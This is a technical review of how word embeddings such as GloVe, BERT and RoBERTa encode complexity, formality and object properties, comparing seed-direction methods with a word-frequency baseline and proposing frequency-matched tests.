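Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, tested seed directions for three aspects of style. They used seven seed pairs for each, such as "help" and "assist" for complexity, "my dad" and "father" for formality, and "fall" and "plummet" for figurativeness. They used the directions to choose the more complex, formal or figurative of two texts with roughly the same meaning. They scored each token by the cosine of its vector with the direction, then averaged the token scores for each text (mean pooling). The frequency baseline treated more common words as simpler, more casual and more literal, using Google's counts from web text.

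The table gives accuracy in per cent with mean pooling. Guessing would score about 50.

| Test | Pairs | Frequency | GloVe | Best contextual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 1,108 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Formality, words and phrases | 367 | 61.0 | 76.8 | 68.7 (BERT-base) |
| Complexity, sentences | 9,978 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 76.5 (multilingual BERT) |
| Formality, sentences | 541 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 82.4 (RoBERTa-large) |
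| Figurativeness, sentences | 243 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 72.9 (BERT-large) |

On the complexity of words and phrases, GloVe leads frequency by about 18 pairs out of 1,108. That lead could easily be due to chance unless the two methods make nearly the same mistakes. On formality, GloVe's lead of almost 16 points is too large to be due to chance.

The figures for contextual models use the best layer and may be slightly too high. Lyu and colleagues say they chose the model and layer on separate validation pairs, but in every column the model they report is also the best of the seven contextual models on the test pairs.

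Frequency doesn't help to judge the complexity of sentences. Two versions of a sentence share many of their words, and very common ones such as "the" may dominate the average. Frequency did significantly worse than guessing on the formality of sentences. Slang, misspellings and unusual punctuation are also rare, so a casual sentence can contain rarer tokens than a formal one. Contextual models had their clearest advantage on sentences. RoBERTa-large reached 86.7% on formality when its vectors were averaged over layers 0 to 23, compared with 82.8% for GloVe.

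### Ratings of single words

Erk and Apidianaki set a harder test, because they compared words with unrelated meanings and included pairs with nearly equal ratings. Their ratings come from a 2015 study by Ellie Pavlick and Ani Nenkova, who defined simple language as the kind people use with children or non-native speakers, and formal language as the kind they use with a superior. Erk and Apidianaki took their seed words from separate data in which people had judged which of two paraphrases was more complex or formal. For their frequency baseline, they ranked words by the logarithm of each word's Google count.

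This table gives extended pairwise order accuracy, with the squared error in brackets for the two methods that use the seed direction as a target.

| Property and model | Frequency | SEED | FIT+SD | FIT+S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, GloVe | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 (1.5) | 0.72 (1.2) |
| Complexity, BERT | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 (3.6) | 0.72 (2.4) |
| Complexity, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.71 (3.9) | 0.73 (2.3) |
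| Formality, GloVe | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 (1.8) | 0.69 (1.6) |
| Formality, BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 (7.8) | 0.69 (3.2) |
| Formality, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 (7.3) | 0.71 (2.4) |

With about 1,200 words, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.01. This test therefore does not show that the BERT seed direction for formality is better than frequency, while the GloVe directions are clearly better. Plain FIT did worse than frequency in all three models, with accuracies between 0.51 and 0.59.

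Adding ratings to the seeds seems to help on both properties in BERT and on formality in RoBERTa. It makes no real difference on complexity in RoBERTa, and FIT+S scores lower than SEED on both properties in GloVe. One likely reason is that Erk and Apidianaki did not retune the mixing weight for the longer lists, so the seeds have little influence on the fit.

Every squared error on the style words is above 1, so each of these methods is less accurate than predicting the mean rating for every word. The errors for SEED are between 31 and 223, which, as with the errors on objects, is implausible for a correctly fitted regression.

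### Object properties in BERT and RoBERTa

For objects, word frequency scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.64 for GloVe's seed directions. Frequency should matter less for objects, since rare animals aren't obviously more dangerous and rare garments aren't obviously cheaper. Erk and Apidianaki say it isn't clear why frequency still scored this well. One possibility is that people write more about large, rich cities and states.

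| Method | BERT: accuracy | BERT: squared error | RoBERTa: accuracy | RoBERTa: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.64 | over 1,000 | 0.57 | over 1,000 |
| FIT | 0.51 | 417.4 | 0.51 | 392.5 |
| FIT+SW | 0.52 | 597.4 | 0.51 | 458.0 |
| FIT+SD | 0.66 | 115.0 | 0.60 | 125.2 |
| FIT+S | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.9 |

RoBERTa's seed directions did no better than frequency, and plain FIT did worse than frequency in both models. FIT+S had the best accuracy, but its squared errors were about twice those from predicting the mean. Across all the tests on objects and style, the only error below 1 was 0.7, for FIT+S on objects in GloVe.

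### The lead of FIT+S on held-out pairs

The accuracies of 0.71 and 0.69 are less impressive than they look, because even a fit with useless predictions for held-out words can score about 0.72 on the extended measure.

The published errors allow a rough correction. Suppose each fit places every training word exactly where its rating puts it, which is possible in BERT and RoBERTa even for style. Let s be the standard deviation of the predictions for held-out words, and r their correlation with the ratings. If everything is normally distributed and the predictions have the right mean, then

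- the squared error is 1 + s² − 2rs
- accuracy on mixed pairs is 1/2 + arcsin((1 + rs) / √(2 + 2s²)) / π
- accuracy on pairs of held-out words is 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Together, the reported error and extended accuracy determine r and s. The table shows what they imply for pairs of held-out words.

| Ratings and model | Frequency | SEED | FIT+S, extended (reported) | FIT+S, held-out pairs (estimated) |
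|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, BERT | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Objects, RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Complexity, BERT | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Complexity, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Formality, BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Formality, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On these estimates, FIT+S beats SEED only for objects in RoBERTa, where it is barely ahead of frequency. If the fits did not place the training words exactly, the true figures lie between the last two columns. The published results therefore don't establish that human ratings improve directions in BERT or RoBERTa. Reporting accuracy on only the held-out pairs would settle this without new data.

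A better loss function might also change the results. Neu and colleagues' ranking loss worked well without seed words, but they used it only with GloVe.

### Why GloVe often wins on single words

BERT and RoBERTa are more capable language models than GloVe, but their results on single words are weaker. This has several plausible causes, not all of which apply to every test.

GloVe learns a word's vector from all its occurrences in billions of words of text, whereas Erk and Apidianaki averaged BERT's vectors over at most ten sentences. Lyu and colleagues gave the models short texts with no surrounding sentence, which is unnatural input for a contextual model. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that context improved predictions for all 58 of their word properties. Averaging over 50 sentences worked best, but a single fixed question about the word's meaning did nearly as well. The lack of context is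 therefore a better explanation for Lyu and colleagues' results than for Erk and Apidianaki's. In Turton's study, described by Carter and colleagues, BERT overtook static vectors when given 250 sentences per word.

The choice of layers probably matters more for Erk and Apidianaki, who used the top four of 24. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the best layers for the formality of words and phrases were almost always 0, 1 or 2, and RoBERTa-large was best on complexity at layer 4. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last fifth of the layers in BERT-type models contained only 7% of the best layers. These results complicate the comparison with frequency, because frequency is also easiest to read from the early layers that are best for formality.

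The larger number of dimensions can hurt only methods that fit a direction to ratings, because the ratings then leave more of the direction undetermined. It therefore can't explain why a seed direction does worse in RoBERTa than in GloVe.

### Anisotropy and standardisation

The remaining cause directly affects seed directions. Contextual vectors tend to be anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. This is mostly due to a few coordinates with very large values, which can obscure relevant differences between words.

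Standardisation corrects for this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculated both from the 14 seed texts for each property, so the method still needed no other data.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions. Over the seeds, the first coordinate has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and the second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The complex seeds differ from the simple ones by (4, 2) on average. "Buy" is at (20, 1.5) and "purchase" is at (60, 3).

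| | Buy | Purchase | Complexity direction | Cosine, buy | Cosine, purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (20, 1.5) | (60, 3) | (4, 2) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Standardised | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 2) | −0.53 | 0.77 |

Before standardisation, both words have almost the same cosine with the direction, and "buy" scores as slightly more complex. The first coordinate contributes 80 of the 83 in the dot product of "buy" with the direction. After standardisation, the second coordinate determines most of the score, and the words are in the right order and far apart. The direction only needs to be divided by the standard deviations, because the means cancel when one seed vector is subtracted from another.

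With mean pooling, standardisation raised the best accuracy of the contextual models on the complexity of words and phrases from 86.2% to 90.4%, which is about 80 more correct pairs than word frequency achieved. On formality, it raised their best accuracy from 68.7% to 74.1%, still below GloVe's 76.8%. Averaged over all models and layers, the gains were about 3 to 5 points for complexity and 5 to 7 for formality.

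This comparison used unstandardised GloVe vectors. The choice of pooling method mattered as much as standardisation. Max pooling, which scores a phrase by its highest-scoring word instead of the average, raised GloVe to 89.4% on complexity, close to the 90.5% for standardised contextual vectors. On formality, standardised contextual vectors with max pooling reached 80.9%, ahead of GloVe's 76.0%. Standardisation therefore removed GloVe's advantage on words and phrases, but gave contextual models only a small lead on complexity.

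Standardisation had mixed results on sentences. With mean pooling, it lowered the best single-layer score on all three tests, for example from 76.5% to 73.9% on complexity. Averaged over all models and layers, accuracy fell by more than 3 points on complexity but rose by 2.5 to 9.3 points on formality, depending on whether Lyu and colleagues used single layers or averages of several. Means and standard deviations from 14 short texts are also imprecise. Calculating them from thousands of words would be an easy improvement, and Erk and Apidianaki's experiments could be repeated with vectors standardised this way.

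### Newer models

GloVe does not keep its advantage on single words against recent large models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested Llama 3 70B on the 52 pairings of a word list and a property that Grand and colleagues analysed. They gave the model examples of descriptions followed by the matching words, then a new description, and used the vector from which the model predicts the next word. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and 48 pairings exceeded 0.5. Grand and colleagues' median in GloVe was 0.47, although they used Pearson's correlation rather than rank correlation. The Llama vectors beat the strongest static vectors on most pairings, with or without the words that had extreme ratings.

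Some of this improvement may come from the input. GloVe has one vector for every use of "whale", while a description specifies one meaning and may mention the property itself, as in "a very large marine mammal". Giving the older models the same descriptions would show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

Xu and colleagues compared their results with other embeddings but don't list frequency among the baselines. Kozlowski and colleagues, who tested Gemma, and Kozlowski and Boutyline, who tested the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, don't report a frequency baseline either. Their scales, such as soft to hard, are less obviously connected with frequency than formality is, but the same is true of object properties, and frequency still scored 0.58 on those.

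### Beating frequency is not independence from it

A direction can outperform frequency and still get much of its accuracy from frequency, but the published scores put some limits on how much. On the formality of words and phrases, frequency was wrong on 39.0% of pairs and GloVe on 23.2%. Even if frequency was also wrong on every pair that GloVe got wrong, GloVe must have been right on at least 41% of the pairs that frequency got wrong. On complexity, the same calculation guarantees only about 10%.

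For single words, similar limits apply to partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what frequency predicts from both the scores and the ratings. Let a be the direction's correlation with the ratings, b the correlation between rarity and the ratings, and x the correlation between the direction's scores and rarity. The partial correlation is

(a − bx) / √((1 − b²)(1 − x²))

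Nobody has published x for these directions, but if a is larger than b, the partial correlation is at least √((a² − b²) / (1 − b²)), whatever x is. For normally distributed scores, the accuracies of 0.74 and 0.65 on complexity in GloVe correspond to a = 0.68 and b = 0.45, so the partial correlation is at least 0.57. For formality in BERT, where the accuracies are 0.64 and 0.63, the minimum is 0.17, and random error in the two scores could eliminate it.

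The GloVe direction for complexity is therefore very unlikely to be just a copy of the Google counts, but its scores could still be strongly related to them. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would mean that the scores share 64% of their variance with frequency, which is compatible with all the published figures.

The direction could also be more accurate than web counts because it measures frequency better. Web counts are an imperfect record of how often the raters have come across a word. Suppose that ratings of complexity correlate at 0.8 with the raters' own experience of rarity, and that this experience correlates at 0.85 with the direction but only 0.57 with the web counts. The direction would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 with the ratings, and the counts at 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46. These are close to the observed values, even though the direction in this example measures only rarity.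 A correlation as low as 0.57 seems unlikely for the counts, but it is quite possible that better measurement of rarity explains some of the direction's extra accuracy.

Another of Lyu and colleagues' corrections removes the main directions of variation from the vectors, which in static vectors closely follow frequency. With mean pooling, this lowered the best contextual accuracy on complexity from 86.2% to 80.3%, below the 83.2% for frequency, but raised it on formality from 68.7% to 76.6%. This would be expected if frequency helps the complexity direction and interferes with the formality direction. The evidence is weak, though, because the removed directions were calculated from the seeds and could contain some of the property itself.

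### Testing words of equal frequency

Neither Erk and Apidianaki nor Lyu and colleagues tested whether a direction still predicts ratings among equally common words.

The simplest version keeps only pairs of held-out words whose base-10 log frequencies differ by less than 0.1, so that the more common word is at most 26% more frequent. Frequency alone should then score close to 0.5, which also checks the matching, and any accuracy above that must come from something other than frequency. Style has enough pairs for this, since with 232 held-out words for complexity and a standard deviation of 0.8 in log frequency, about 1,900 of the 26,796 pairs would qualify. A list of 50 objects would provide only about 90 of its 1,225 pairs, so researchers would have to combine results across properties.

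Another version divides the words into groups of similar frequency and measures accuracy within each group. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) splits the 1,000 most common words into ten such groups and studies how the arrangement of the vectors changes during training. The same groups could be used to test a property direction.

The control for word frequency should include more than one count. The collection of norms that Tikhomirova and Wulff used has ten frequency measures, from sources such as blogs, newspapers and film subtitles, as well as ratings of how familiar words are and the age at which people learn them. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully separate these related properties. Matching words on several of these measures would make it much harder for a direction to succeed only because it measures rarity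 better than any single count does.

Researchers can also control for frequency by choosing seed pairs in which the formal word is as common as the informal one. If accuracy falls sharply, the original direction probably relied on frequency. For GloVe, they can also train vectors on the shuffled text of Valentini and colleagues. A formality direction built from these vectors can reflect only frequency, so its accuracy shows how much a seed direction can achieve from frequency alone.

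The original direction could still be suitable for predicting ratings even if it scored lower on words matched for frequency, because people may rate a word as complex partly because they rarely encounter it.
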